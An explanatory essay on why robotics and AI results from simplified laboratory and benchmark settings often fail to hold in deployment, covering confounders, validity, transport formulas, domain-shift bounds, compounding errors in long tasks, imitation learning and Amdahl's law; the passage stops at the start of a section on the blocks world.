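# From simplified research settings to real-world deployment in robotics and AI

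## What research settings leave out and what deployment requires

Researchers usually test robots and AI systems in settings simpler than the ones where people will use them. For example, a robot arm works at a bare table, or a language model answers exam questions that each have one right answer. Simple settings let researchers find out what causes what, but they also make a good result hard to interpret for anyone planning deployment, meaning regular use of a system for its real purpose, by or among people who are not its researchers. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from statistics, the philosophy of science and the methodology of social experiments.

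In a hypothetical example, a laboratory tests a robot arm on one task, picking up any of twenty known products from a clear, well-lit table and putting it in a bin. The arm succeeds about nine times in ten. A shop then wants it to do the same in its stockroom, where the products sit in half-open cartons, one ceiling light is out and staff squeeze past with trolleys. Real projects come close to this example. In *From Pixels to Shelf*, Peron, Fernandez-Ayala and Segelmark (2025) describe a shelf-stocking robot that succeeded in over 98% of more than 700 pick-and-place operations in a mock supermarket, but they still judged it worse than human workers on performance and cost.

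### Why researchers hold conditions fixed

Laboratory researchers fix the lighting, the products and their starting positions so that they can attribute a change in the success rate to the new gripper or algorithm they are testing. This control matters a great deal when the robot's behavior is learned. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) compared two policies (programs that turn camera images into arm movements) for folding a T-shirt. The overall success rates were close, at 72% and 80%. But both policies always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth, so an unlucky draw of positions could have made either one look much worse.

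The team then reorganised its laboratory and reran one of the policies from four of the same positions. The policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from those positions before the move, but it failed all 8 runs afterwards. Eight runs is a small sample, but a policy that still had a 65% chance of success on each run would have only about a 0.02% chance of failing all eight.

Keeping conditions constant on real hardware takes effort. *CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, reuses the same starting layouts for every model it compares. Conditions can still vary despite such efforts. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a set of tests on low-cost arms, two trials began from a wrongly reset scene, the room light varied, and a carton and some velcro wore out during testing.

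Philosophers of science call this kind of deliberate simplification an idealisation. It removes or fixes features of the real situation so that researchers can study one effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives frictionless planes and all-knowing economic agents as standard examples, both of which exist only in theory. *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi, 2022) summarises the account of the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who also described a physical version, in which the experimenter simplifies a piece of the world itself, as with the cleared table. McMullin credited Galileo with the reasoning behind it, which was to study the causes one at a time and then combine them, whereas in a stockroom they all act at once.

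### Confounders and complications

A confounder is a factor that influences both the thing being tested and the outcome, so people can mistake the confounder's effect for that of the thing being tested. Suppose the arm picks up 90% of products in bright light and 60% in dim light, whichever gripper it has. The laboratory runs the old gripper mostly in the evening (20 bright trials, 80 dim) and the new one mostly at midday (80 bright, 20 dim). The old gripper scores 66% and the new one 84%, but the 18-point difference comes entirely from the time of day.

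The laboratory can alternate the grippers so that the time of day no longer determines which one is on the arm, or it can cover the windows and keep the lamps at a constant brightness so that the time of day no longer affects success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating policies within one session, without telling the evaluator which is running.

Textbooks long defined a confounder as any variable associated with both treatment and outcome. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain that this definition is inadequate because holding some such variables constant creates bias where there was none. Suppose a laboratory records which sessions start late. Sessions start late when the technician is away, which also determines which gripper is on the arm, or when a delivery of fresh products fails, which leaves worn ones on the table. Lateness is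 then associated with both the gripper and success, but causes neither. Among late sessions, if the technician was present, the delivery must have failed. An analyst who looks only at those sessions will therefore blame the gripper used on such days for failures that the worn products caused.

Their definition avoids this. It uses $A$ for the treatment and $Y_a$ for the outcome that would occur under treatment $a$. A set of factors $S$ removes confounding if $Y_a$ is independent of $A$ once the analyst holds $S$ constant. A confounder is a pre-treatment factor that belongs to at least one minimal set, meaning a set that removes confounding and has no smaller subset that does.

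Most of the difficulties in a stockroom are complications rather than confounders, because they affect the outcome but are unrelated to which gripper the laboratory chose to test. If dim light falls equally on trials of both grippers, it lowers both scores and the comparison stays fair, although the gap between the scores may differ from what it would be in bright light.

AI research also has confounders, and König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) identify calendar time as one in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. Newer families of AI models need much less computing power to reach a given score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule). Better model designs could explain this, but so could changes in training data, which developers increasingly tuned towards benchmark tasks over the same years.

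### Internal and external validity

Internal validity is how well a study shows that what it tested caused the result in the study's own setting. External validity is how far the result holds for other people, places, times or conditions. Both terms come from the social scientist Donald Campbell and his collaborators, and the usual view is that experimenters trade one for the other. In the gripper comparison, fixed lamps make the result more trustworthy but limit the evidence to one level of brightness.

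Jiménez-Buedo and Miller (2010), in *Why a Trade-Off?*, dispute that there is a general trade-off between internal and external validity. If a study cannot show that the gripper caused the improvement, there is no finding to carry into the stockroom, so giving up internal validity gains nothing. They also argue that fixing a variable at one value narrows a result, rather than the artificial setting itself, and that an experimenter can often randomise over the variable's values instead. A trial in a real shop can be narrow too. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) covers a one-day trial in a single operating shop in Shanghai, after which two of the six robots were not good enough to stay in use.

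Their argument seems logically right, but limited budgets bring back much of the tension. Randomising over light levels and layouts keeps the comparison fair and makes its results apply more widely. It also makes the scores vary more, so the laboratory needs more trials to detect the same improvement, and each trial on hardware takes somebody's time. In AI, researchers who lack the computing power to train a large model many times experiment on small ones, which König and colleagues describe as gaining internal validity at the risk of external validity. Sometimes this works very well. They cite a team that predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. In other cases the predictions failed once the mix of training data changed. Researchers cannot tell which case applies from experiments on small models alone.

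Benchmark scores have the same limits. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) give three conditions for a score to support a claim about new cases from the same source: the model must be independent of the test cases, the cases must be drawn independently from one population, and there must be enough of them. Any wider claim needs further assumptions, which researchers should state and defend. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) go further for deployed systems and treat the operating conditions as part of the claim. On that view, a claim of 98% success in a mock supermarket is incomplete unless it names that setting.

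Jiménez-Buedo later objected that the two-way split drops half of Campbell's scheme, including construct validity, which is whether a study measures what it is meant to measure. The omission matters when a laboratory tests how well a robot picks up items but the robot's job in a shop would be to restock shelves.

### Eight simplifications and the dependencies behind them

A dependency is a condition that must hold, or a step that must succeed, for a deployed system to do its job. Anything the researcher fixed, supplied by hand or left out can become a dependency in deployment, where someone else has to handle it. Eight such simplifications are common in both robotics and AI.

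The laboratory's arm handles a fixed set of objects. Peron and colleagues gave their robot a database of product dimensions and trained separate recognition software for some products but not all, because each needs its own dataset. MNIST, a classic benchmark for reading handwriting, also has a fixed set, since every image is a digit from 0 to 9. Shops change their packaging and stock new products, so the shop or its supplier has to keep the catalogue current and deal with products that are missing from it.

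Tests also tend to provide all the information a system needs. The supermarket robot had a map of the room and small printed markers at known positions along the shelves. Medical benchmarks often include every fact needed for a diagnosis. Outside the test, shop staff have to update the map when shelves move, and patients have to know which symptoms are worth mentioning. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) suspect that toy scenarios and sanitised data explain part of why operational results fall short of laboratory results. They add that the most compelling examples tend to come up at practitioners' workshops and are hard to cite.

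Defining a clear goal takes effort even in a laboratory. Three members of Kress-Gazit's team watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over; two called it a failure and one called it a success. An AI benchmark settles such questions in advance by specifying the correct answer. In deployment, the manager or user has to decide, because "restock the drinks" doesn't specify whether a dented can goes on the shelf, and a request for "a good summary" is just as unclear.

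In robot experiments, someone has to put the products back after every trial. *AutoEval* (2025) uses a learned program to do this, and its accuracy improves when people filter out the failed resets afterwards. AI benchmarks reset automatically because each question starts a new conversation, but in a long exchange an early misunderstanding stays in the record. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) deliberately removes the reset. One of its tasks starts just after a missed grasp, with the drink still on the shelf and the gripper empty beside it. In a working stockroom, a member of staff has to pick up a fallen box if the robot can't.

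Failure in a laboratory is mostly harmless. *CLIFT* describes a policy that let a bottle slip and tip over, then continued the insertion movement with an empty hand. *RoboLight* (2026) reports similar behaviour under changed lighting. At a test table, this means one failed trial, just as a wrong exam answer means one lost mark for a language model. When a robot handles glass bottles in a stockroom, or a patient acts on a model's answer, the organisation running the system needs a way to notice the error, stop it and repair the damage.

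In research, experts usually operate the system being tested. Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise against letting the people who trained a robot also evaluate it, because they know how to arrange a scene to give the robot the best chance of success. In one medical benchmark, seven physicians averaging 24 years of experience wrote and reviewed the questions. After deployment, the users are people such as part-time shop staff or worried members of the public consulting a medical chatbot. The employer has to train and support its staff, or the developer has to build a system that still works when beginners use it.

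Many tests are scored automatically. In *RoboBenchMart* (2025), a simulated shop, a picking task counts as done when an item of the right type is in the basket, the other items have not moved and the robot has stopped moving. Coding benchmarks often check a program's output with prepared tests. Ordinary work has no automatic score, so a supervisor, a colleague or eventually a customer has to check the result.

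Research settings also usually have no other people in them. Peron and colleagues tested for overnight work in a closed shop, which matches how retailers already restock. A shop could keep this simplification by running the robot at night, without giving it any new ability. The equivalent simplification in AI is harder to keep, because a benchmark treats the model's answer as the final decision, while in use a person reads the answer and may misunderstand or ignore it.

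### Three ways a result fails to carry over

Sometimes research and deployment settings differ only in how often each kind of object appears. Suppose a robot arm picks up 95% of boxes and 60% of bottles. Its overall success rate is 91.5% on a test table with nine boxes to every bottle, but 77.5% in a stockroom with equal numbers of each, even though it is no worse at picking up either object. Anyone who knows the two separate rates and the stockroom's mix can calculate the lower figure in advance by weighting each rate by that object's share of the stock.

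Reweighting does not help when a condition appears that the study never varied. If the laboratory handled only dry cans, it has no success rate for cans wet with condensation. The new condition may ruin performance, as the laboratory reorganisation did, or it may hardly matter. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) reports an experiment that cut the room light to about one eleventh and tested four policies in a total of 80 trials. The camera images were barely darker, so the policies received nearly the same input as before. *RoboLight* found that changed lighting caused failures, mostly because the robot misjudged where the object was, though it ran only 20 trials per task under each change. Somebody has to test the new condition or understand the mechanism well enough to predict its effect.

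The job may also be larger than the task tested. According to Ginanjar (2026), in *FamilyMart Pakai Robot AI untuk Isi Ulang Rak Minuman*, the Japanese convenience-store chain FamilyMart plans to introduce robots that restock drinks from behind the refrigerated shelves, starting in January 2027, and aims to cut working time by 70%. The robot moves drinks from a rear shelf to the fridge, and Master Blaster (2026), in *FamilyMart’s “physical AI” robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan*, asks who fills the rear shelf. One anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked with the robot described placing set numbers of items in exact spots and calling for help when it failed. This comment is weak evidence about how often the robot fails, but the rear shelf is part of the design and would still need filling even if the robot picked every drink correctly.

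A result can fail to carry over in more than one of these ways. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in a medical case. Language models identified the right condition 95% of the time from complete, doctor-written descriptions. Accuracy fell to 83% with questions that patients wrote, and to 64% with back-and-forth conversation. This 31-point drop comes from conditions that the benchmark had never varied but that a better benchmark could include. In a randomised trial with real users, accuracy was 34%. Raman and colleagues attribute the last 30 points to the user having to take in the advice and make the decision, and they argue that only studies of people can measure that part. The numbers come from a single trial, and the split of the 31 points between patient-written questions and conversation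 depends on the order in which the analysts take them.

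## When a result carries over, and what each added step costs

Reweighting the success rates for boxes and bottles worked because each rate was the same in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, generalize this calculation and set out when it is valid. They study transportability, which is whether researchers can use an experiment in one population to calculate the size of an effect in another, where they can only observe.

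### The transport formula

In its simplest form, their formula is:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here $x$ is the treatment, such as using a certain robot; $y$ is the outcome, such as a successful pick; and $z$ is a condition that affects the outcome, such as the light level. Writing $do(x)$ means that the experimenters set the treatment themselves rather than just observing cases where someone had chosen it, so $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ is the robot's success rate in the laboratory at one light level. The asterisk marks the new site, and $P^*(z)$ is the share of picks there that happen at that light level. The sum $\sum_z$ is over all light levels, and the left-hand side is the success rate to expect at the site.

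Suppose the robot succeeds on 98% of picks in bright light and 60% in dim light. In the laboratory, 95% of picks happen in bright light, so the reported success rate is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%. In the stockroom, only 40% do, so the rate is 0.40 × 98% + 0.60 × 60% = 75.2%. The shop could have predicted this drop of almost 21 points before buying anything by measuring the stockroom's light with a light meter.

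Like any reweighting, the formula can't supply a success rate for a condition the laboratory never tested, but it does show how much remains unknown. Suppose a timer sometimes switches the stockroom lights off, so that 40% of picks happen in bright light, 50% in dim light and 10% in darkness. The bright and dim picks contribute 69.2 points to the overall rate. The laboratory has no success rate for darkness, so the remaining picks could add anything from 0 to 10 points, and more trials in bright or dim light would not narrow that range. If the laboratory had kept its lamps on full throughout, it would have reported 98%, and that result would show only that the success rate in the original stockroom lies between 39.2% and 99.2%.

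The calculation also assumes that the success rate at each level of light is the same in both places. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. Reweighting by age is reasonable if people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. If nobody recorded age, the researchers might reweight by language skill instead, because it is correlated with age. But New Yorkers with a given level of skill may be much older or younger than people in Los Angeles with the same skill, so they may respond differently.

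The robot laboratory would make this mistake if it recorded the time of day instead of the light. Suppose the robot always picked in bright light during the day and in dim light in the evening. A shop that does half its picking in the daytime would then expect 79%, but if its windowless stockroom is dim all day, it will get 60%.

The formula also needs changing when the treatment affects the condition. Pearl and Bareinboim's example is a biological marker that lies between a drug and a disease. In the robot's case, a bulky gripper could cast a shadow over the product it is reaching for. If the shadow turns half of the stockroom's bright picks into dim ones, only 20% of picks are bright and the success rate is 67.6% instead of 75.2%. The correct weight is $P^*(z \mid do(x))$, the mix of light with the robot at work, which cannot be measured in an empty stockroom.

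Data on conditions and outcomes at the two sites cannot always show which version applies, because different causal structures can produce identical data. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore ask researchers to draw a diagram of what causes what and to mark every mechanism that might differ between the sites. Researchers who leave the outcome unmarked are assuming that the robot does equally well at both sites under the same light. If they mark every variable, they can learn nothing about the new site from the experiment. They have to base the diagram on knowledge from outside the data, such as how the robot's camera works. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers would rather "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", since an explicit assumption invites criticism. The complaint seems to fit many papers on robots and AI, which list their limitations but leave the reader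 to guess which sites the headline figure should hold for.

### Cartwright's shielded arrangements

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright gives a general reason to doubt that laboratory rates stay the same elsewhere. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she argues that law-like behaviour appears only where a stable arrangement of parts is shielded from outside influences. She calls such an arrangement a nomological machine. Some exist in nature, such as the planets orbiting the sun with little to disturb them, but people have to build most of them. She thinks there may be no law that covers what happens outside these arrangements. Her best-known example, taken from Otto Neurath, is a banknote swept by the wind across a city square. Physicists have no model that predicts where it will land, and Cartwright sees no good reason to believe that the laws of mechanics govern its whole path.

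On this view, the 98% success rate describes the whole setup of arm, table, lamps and technicians who keep the trolleys away. It gives no basis for expecting any particular rate from the arm outside that setup.

Defenders of universal laws, such as the philosopher Carl Hoefer, reject Cartwright's conclusion. The banknote would be just as hard to predict if the laws held everywhere, because its path depends on countless small movements of air that nobody has measured. Failure to predict it is therefore weak evidence that the laws don't hold outside the laboratory. This reply seems convincing about physics, but it is less useful to someone buying a robot, because nobody can calculate an arm's success rate in a stockroom from the laws of mechanics, whether or not they are universal. Cartwright also allows that causes can have stable tendencies, or capacities, that persist from place to place.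 A gripper with softer fingers may tend to hold bottles better in the stockroom too, even if nobody can say by how much.

A more practical answer to her argument is that people can build the shielding at the site. Factories put robots behind fences, with fixed lamps and parts that arrive in the same position each time. The supermarket robot that works at night in a closed shop has some of this protection. Results carry over to such places because somebody has paid to make them resemble the laboratory, so the cost of deployment should include the fence and lamps.

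### A bound on error in a new setting

Pearl and Bareinboim's method needs a causal diagram. Machine-learning theorists have asked what they can guarantee without one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into two classes. Their example is a spam filter that learned from one group of people's email and then has to work for a new user. They prove that:

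$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

The classifier $h$ has error rate $\epsilon_S(h)$ in the source setting, where it was trained, and $\epsilon_T(h)$ in the target setting, where people will use it. $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the distributions of inputs in the two settings, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of classifiers that training could have produced.

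The divergence term $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how much the source and target inputs differ for classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. Two classifiers may disagree with each other more often on one set of inputs than on the other, and the divergence is twice the largest such gap over all pairs in $\mathcal{H}$. The last term, $\lambda$, is the best joint error, the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. Estimating the divergence from samples adds a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

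To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest joint error. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a target input, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on target inputs exceeds their rate on source inputs by at most half the divergence. On a source input, they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding up these error rates gives the bound.

If a filter has a source error of 4%, half the divergence is 30 points and the best joint error is 5%, then its error for the new user is at most 39%. This bound is a poor forecast of the actual error, which could be 39%, 4% or even lower, because the divergence term allows for the pair of classifiers that the change of setting affects most. The change may affect this filter much less.

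A harmless difference can make the bound useless. Suppose the laboratory floor is grey and the stockroom floor is green, and $\mathcal{H}$ includes both a classifier that responds only to green floors and one that gives the same answer for every input. These two classifiers never disagree in the laboratory and always disagree in the stockroom, so half the divergence is 100 points. The bound then permits any error rate, even for a product recogniser that ignores the floor.

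Measuring the best joint error requires correct answers from the new setting. Suppose the laboratory counts dented cans as fit for sale and the shop counts them as rejects. Even if the images are identical in both places, so that the divergence is zero, every classifier will be wrong about the dented cans in one place or the other. If a tenth of the cans are dented, $\lambda$ is therefore at least 10%. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that, because they assume no particular relationship between the two settings, they can only state the error relative to the best joint classifier.

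The theory is more useful as a guide to collecting data. One can roughly estimate the divergence without labels by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and measuring its accuracy. A few labelled examples from the new setting help further. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that gives weight $\alpha$ to errors on target data and $1-\alpha$ to errors on source data, which multiplies the penalty for changing settings by $1-\alpha$. Putting too much weight on a handful of target examples makes the classifier unreliable because the sample is small. When they tried this on sentiment classification, an intermediate weight beat using either dataset alone and also beat weighting every example equally.

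### Models that tie on the test set

Two classifiers with the same source error can have very different errors in the new setting. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is a common reason why models perform worse than expected in deployment. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Developers can't use these test results to choose among the models, so arbitrary details of training determine which one they get.

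Their simplest case is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. Early data can be used to estimate this difference, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ per day with $D = 10$ days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. Both fit the first weeks equally well, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infectious in the first case and fewer than 5% in the second.

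The same thing happens with neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. On the usual test, all the copies scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the usual test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images.

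Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs showed a similar pattern. Their scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The new-camera set was much smaller, at 287 images against 3,712, but a statistical check suggested that its size did not easily explain the difference.

Underspecification differs from a mismatch between training and use. As an example of a mismatch, D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did help predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any model that scored as well as possible would have used them, and retraining with another seed would not have helped. The 50 image classifiers were underspecified. Some copies did better than others on damaged photographs without scoring lower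 on ordinary ones, and developers could have kept those copies if they had tested on damaged photographs.

These models date from 2020 and were tested on photographs damaged at the benchmark's highest setting, so the exact spreads are a poor guide to current systems. A larger image model in the same study had a narrower spread on pixelated images but a wider one on images with altered contrast. The reasoning still applies to current systems, because $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ in the transport formula describes one particular trained model. When a supplier retrains a robot's software and gets the same laboratory score, the old success rates for dim light may no longer hold.

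### Steps in series

So far the outcome has been a single pick or a single classification, but restocking a shelf takes many actions in a row. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a laboratory that tests one step at a time would report 99%. But if the steps are independent and the job needs all 100 of them to succeed, the chance of completing it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

Retrying failed steps can make the whole task much more likely to succeed. If the robot gets one more attempt at each step, and that attempt also succeeds 99% of the time whatever went wrong before, then a step fails for good only once in 10,000 times. The robot then completes all 100 steps 99% of the time. But someone or something has to notice the failure, and the failure has to be reversible. A robot can try again after closing its gripper on air, but not after smashing a bottle. The second attempt must also have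 a real chance of success, which it lacks if the same glare hides the product both times.

| What happens after a failed step | Chance that all 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| No retry | 37% |
| One independent retry, every failure noticed and reversible | 99% |
| The same, but 1 failure in 10 goes unnoticed or is irreversible | 90% |
| The same, but half of failures go unnoticed or are irreversible | 60% |
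| Every failure noticed and reversible, but half of retries fail | 61% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* how long a task a language model can complete. If the model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects itself, its success rate falls to $s$ at a task length of $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$ steps. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing about 693. This improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

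They then tested whether $p$ stays constant by having models keep a running total. Each model had a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn it received a word, looked up its number and added it to the total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to still be correct after 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

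To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. Adding more errors made the models less accurate at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the record was entirely correct, so length alone accounted for some of the decline. Earlier errors still reduced the accuracy of larger models, but not of models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. One of these, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. The formula therefore overestimates how well some models perform, because their errors lead to more errors, and underestimates how well any model that corrects itself performs.

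Checking each step can make very long tasks possible. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate language model call, repeated the call until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other, and discarded answers whose form suggested an error. The system used relatively small models and completed the puzzle without error.

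Their mathematics shows why voting is so powerful. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability:

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If each vote is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing all the moves correctly. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to about 99%.

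The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues take the division into steps as given, and *LEAD* (2026) reports that language models need to break long puzzles into parts to stay reliable. Their method also works only if the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one. Most importantly, a wrong vote does no harm, because the system counts the votes before it makes the move. A robot can compare several plans for a grasp in the same way, but if it knocks a carton over while carrying one out, it has to deal with the fallen carton.

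### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Many robots learn by imitation, using recordings of a human expert to learn to predict what the expert would do. The recordings mostly show things going well, so after a mistake the robot may face a scene that appears in none of them, which makes another mistake more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

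Let $\epsilon$ be the chance of a mistake per step in situations that the expert would have reached, and let $T$ be the number of steps. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the robot somewhere so unfamiliar that it gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake on step 1 then results in $T$ errors, a first mistake on step 2 results in $T-1$, and so on. The expected total is at most $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1% and 100 steps, that is about 5 errors, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect later steps. With 200 steps, it is about 20. Ross and Bagnell's limit, $T^2\epsilon$, grows in the same way, and in some problems the errors do grow that fast.

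The remedy is to collect corrections in the situations the learner gets itself into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which first trains the learner on the expert's demonstrations. The learner then attempts the task itself, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches. DAgger adds these corrections to the data, retrains the learner and repeats the process.

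One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. More recordings of good driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the learner that only imitated often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the data never showed what to do when pressed up against one.

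With DAgger, the learner's shortfall against the expert grows in proportion to $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the shortfall grows only in proportion to the task's length, $T$. If the mistake can't be undone, such as smashing a bottle, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before. Recovery was easy in the game because it put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall. DAgger also needs an expert willing to label many situations, including many that a competent person would never get into.

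A later theoretical paper, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), shows that with plain imitation, the gap between learner and expert need not grow with the square of the task's length. The result requires a training objective that penalises the learner more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. The expert must also act predictably, the same policy must serve for every step, and the learner must be able to represent what the expert does. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap in length-adjusted scores did not widen as tasks got longer.

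Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reach a much more pessimistic result for robots whose actions are continuous, such as the angle of a joint. A learner that picks from a short list can match the expert exactly, but one that picks an angle will nearly always be slightly off. They prove that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where small disturbances die away on their own. This is because the demonstrations may fit two different systems, and the corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other.

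This is a worst case they constructed, so it doesn't contradict the good results on the walking robot. It also applies only to simple learners, whose actions vary smoothly with the situation and include at most a fixed amount of random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues find that more complex policies can avoid it, and so can simple ones if the expert's demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations.

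One popular technique is action chunking, in which the robot plans several actions at once and carries them out before observing again. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), policies that made a new decision at every step, but from slightly old observations, did about as well as policies that used chunks. This casts doubt on the natural assumption that chunking helps by reducing the number of decisions.

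Researchers can measure whether robots recover from small errors. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to one action in twelve simulated tasks, including opening drawers and picking up cans, and tracked the resulting deviation. In most situations the change was too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, the deviation grew more often than it shrank. Letting the robot replan at every step seldom turned growth into clear recovery. Goyal concludes that developers should train recovery explicitly rather than expect it to emerge from ordinary imitation. Simulation only approximates the physics of contact, but these tests directly check an assumption that much of the theory takes for granted.

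### Amdahl's law and the steps that stay slow

Extra steps also take time. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a part takes up a fraction $f$ of the original time and becomes $k$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Amdahl was writing about computers with many processors, but the arithmetic applies to any job whose steps follow one another. A 100-day software project might have 30 days of coding, 25 of review and testing, 25 of deciding what to build and 20 of waiting for approval. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, coding takes 3 days and the project takes 73, which is 1.37 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would take 70 days, so faster coding alone can't make the project more than 1.43 times faster.

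The arithmetic of this law is right, but it assumes that the other 70 days stay as they are. People often rely on that assumption when they use the law to argue that AI cannot speed up some kind of work by much. If automated tests halve the time for review and testing, the project takes 60.5 days. If the team can also seek approval while it is still deciding what to build, it saves another 20 days, and the whole project becomes almost 2.5 times faster. The other steps can also take longer. Faster coding may produce more code to check, and software firms have measured a bottleneck in code review. If review and testing grow from 25 days to 45, the project takes 93 days, which cancels most of the time saved by faster coding.

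The size of the job may change too. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with faster computers tend to tackle bigger problems in the same time. A team that kept its 100-day schedule and still spent 30 days coding could write ten times as much code. Its output, measured in days of work at the old speed, would rise from 100 to 370. This is a gain only if 70 days of planning, review and approval are still enough for ten times the code, which is doubtful for most software.

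Whether a step has to stay therefore depends on the step. Concrete needs time to harden, and a trial of a drug's effects after six months takes at least six months. A weekly approval meeting may exist only because nobody has cancelled it. Review is a harder case because it is often when people notice failures they can still reverse. A team that drops it saves 25 days but may also lose the retries that raise the chance of success from 37% to 99%.

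The same question applies to the rear shelf behind FamilyMart's drinks robot. In the present design someone has to fill the shelf, but a supplier could perhaps deliver the drinks in racks that slide into place. That would save the shop time, although some of the work might move to the supplier's warehouse.

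## Toy worlds in early AI and the arguments over them

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, many AI researchers wrote programs for toy worlds, settings with so few objects and rules that a programmer could write them all down. Critics argued that such programs would never lead to anything useful outside those settings. Half a century later, we can compare what both sides expected with what happened. History is an imperfect test because it happened only once, and a line of research can end for lack of money even if its ideas are good, but it covers far more time than any experiment on the question could.

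### The blocks world and SHRDLU

The best-known toy world was the blocks world, a table with some blocks and pyramids that a single hand moves one at a time. It is easy to describe, but adding blocks soon makes it too big to search exhaustively. If we ignore where the stacks stand on the table, three different blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, ten in about 59 million, and twenty in over 300 billion billion. A program therefore has to work out which moves are worth considering.

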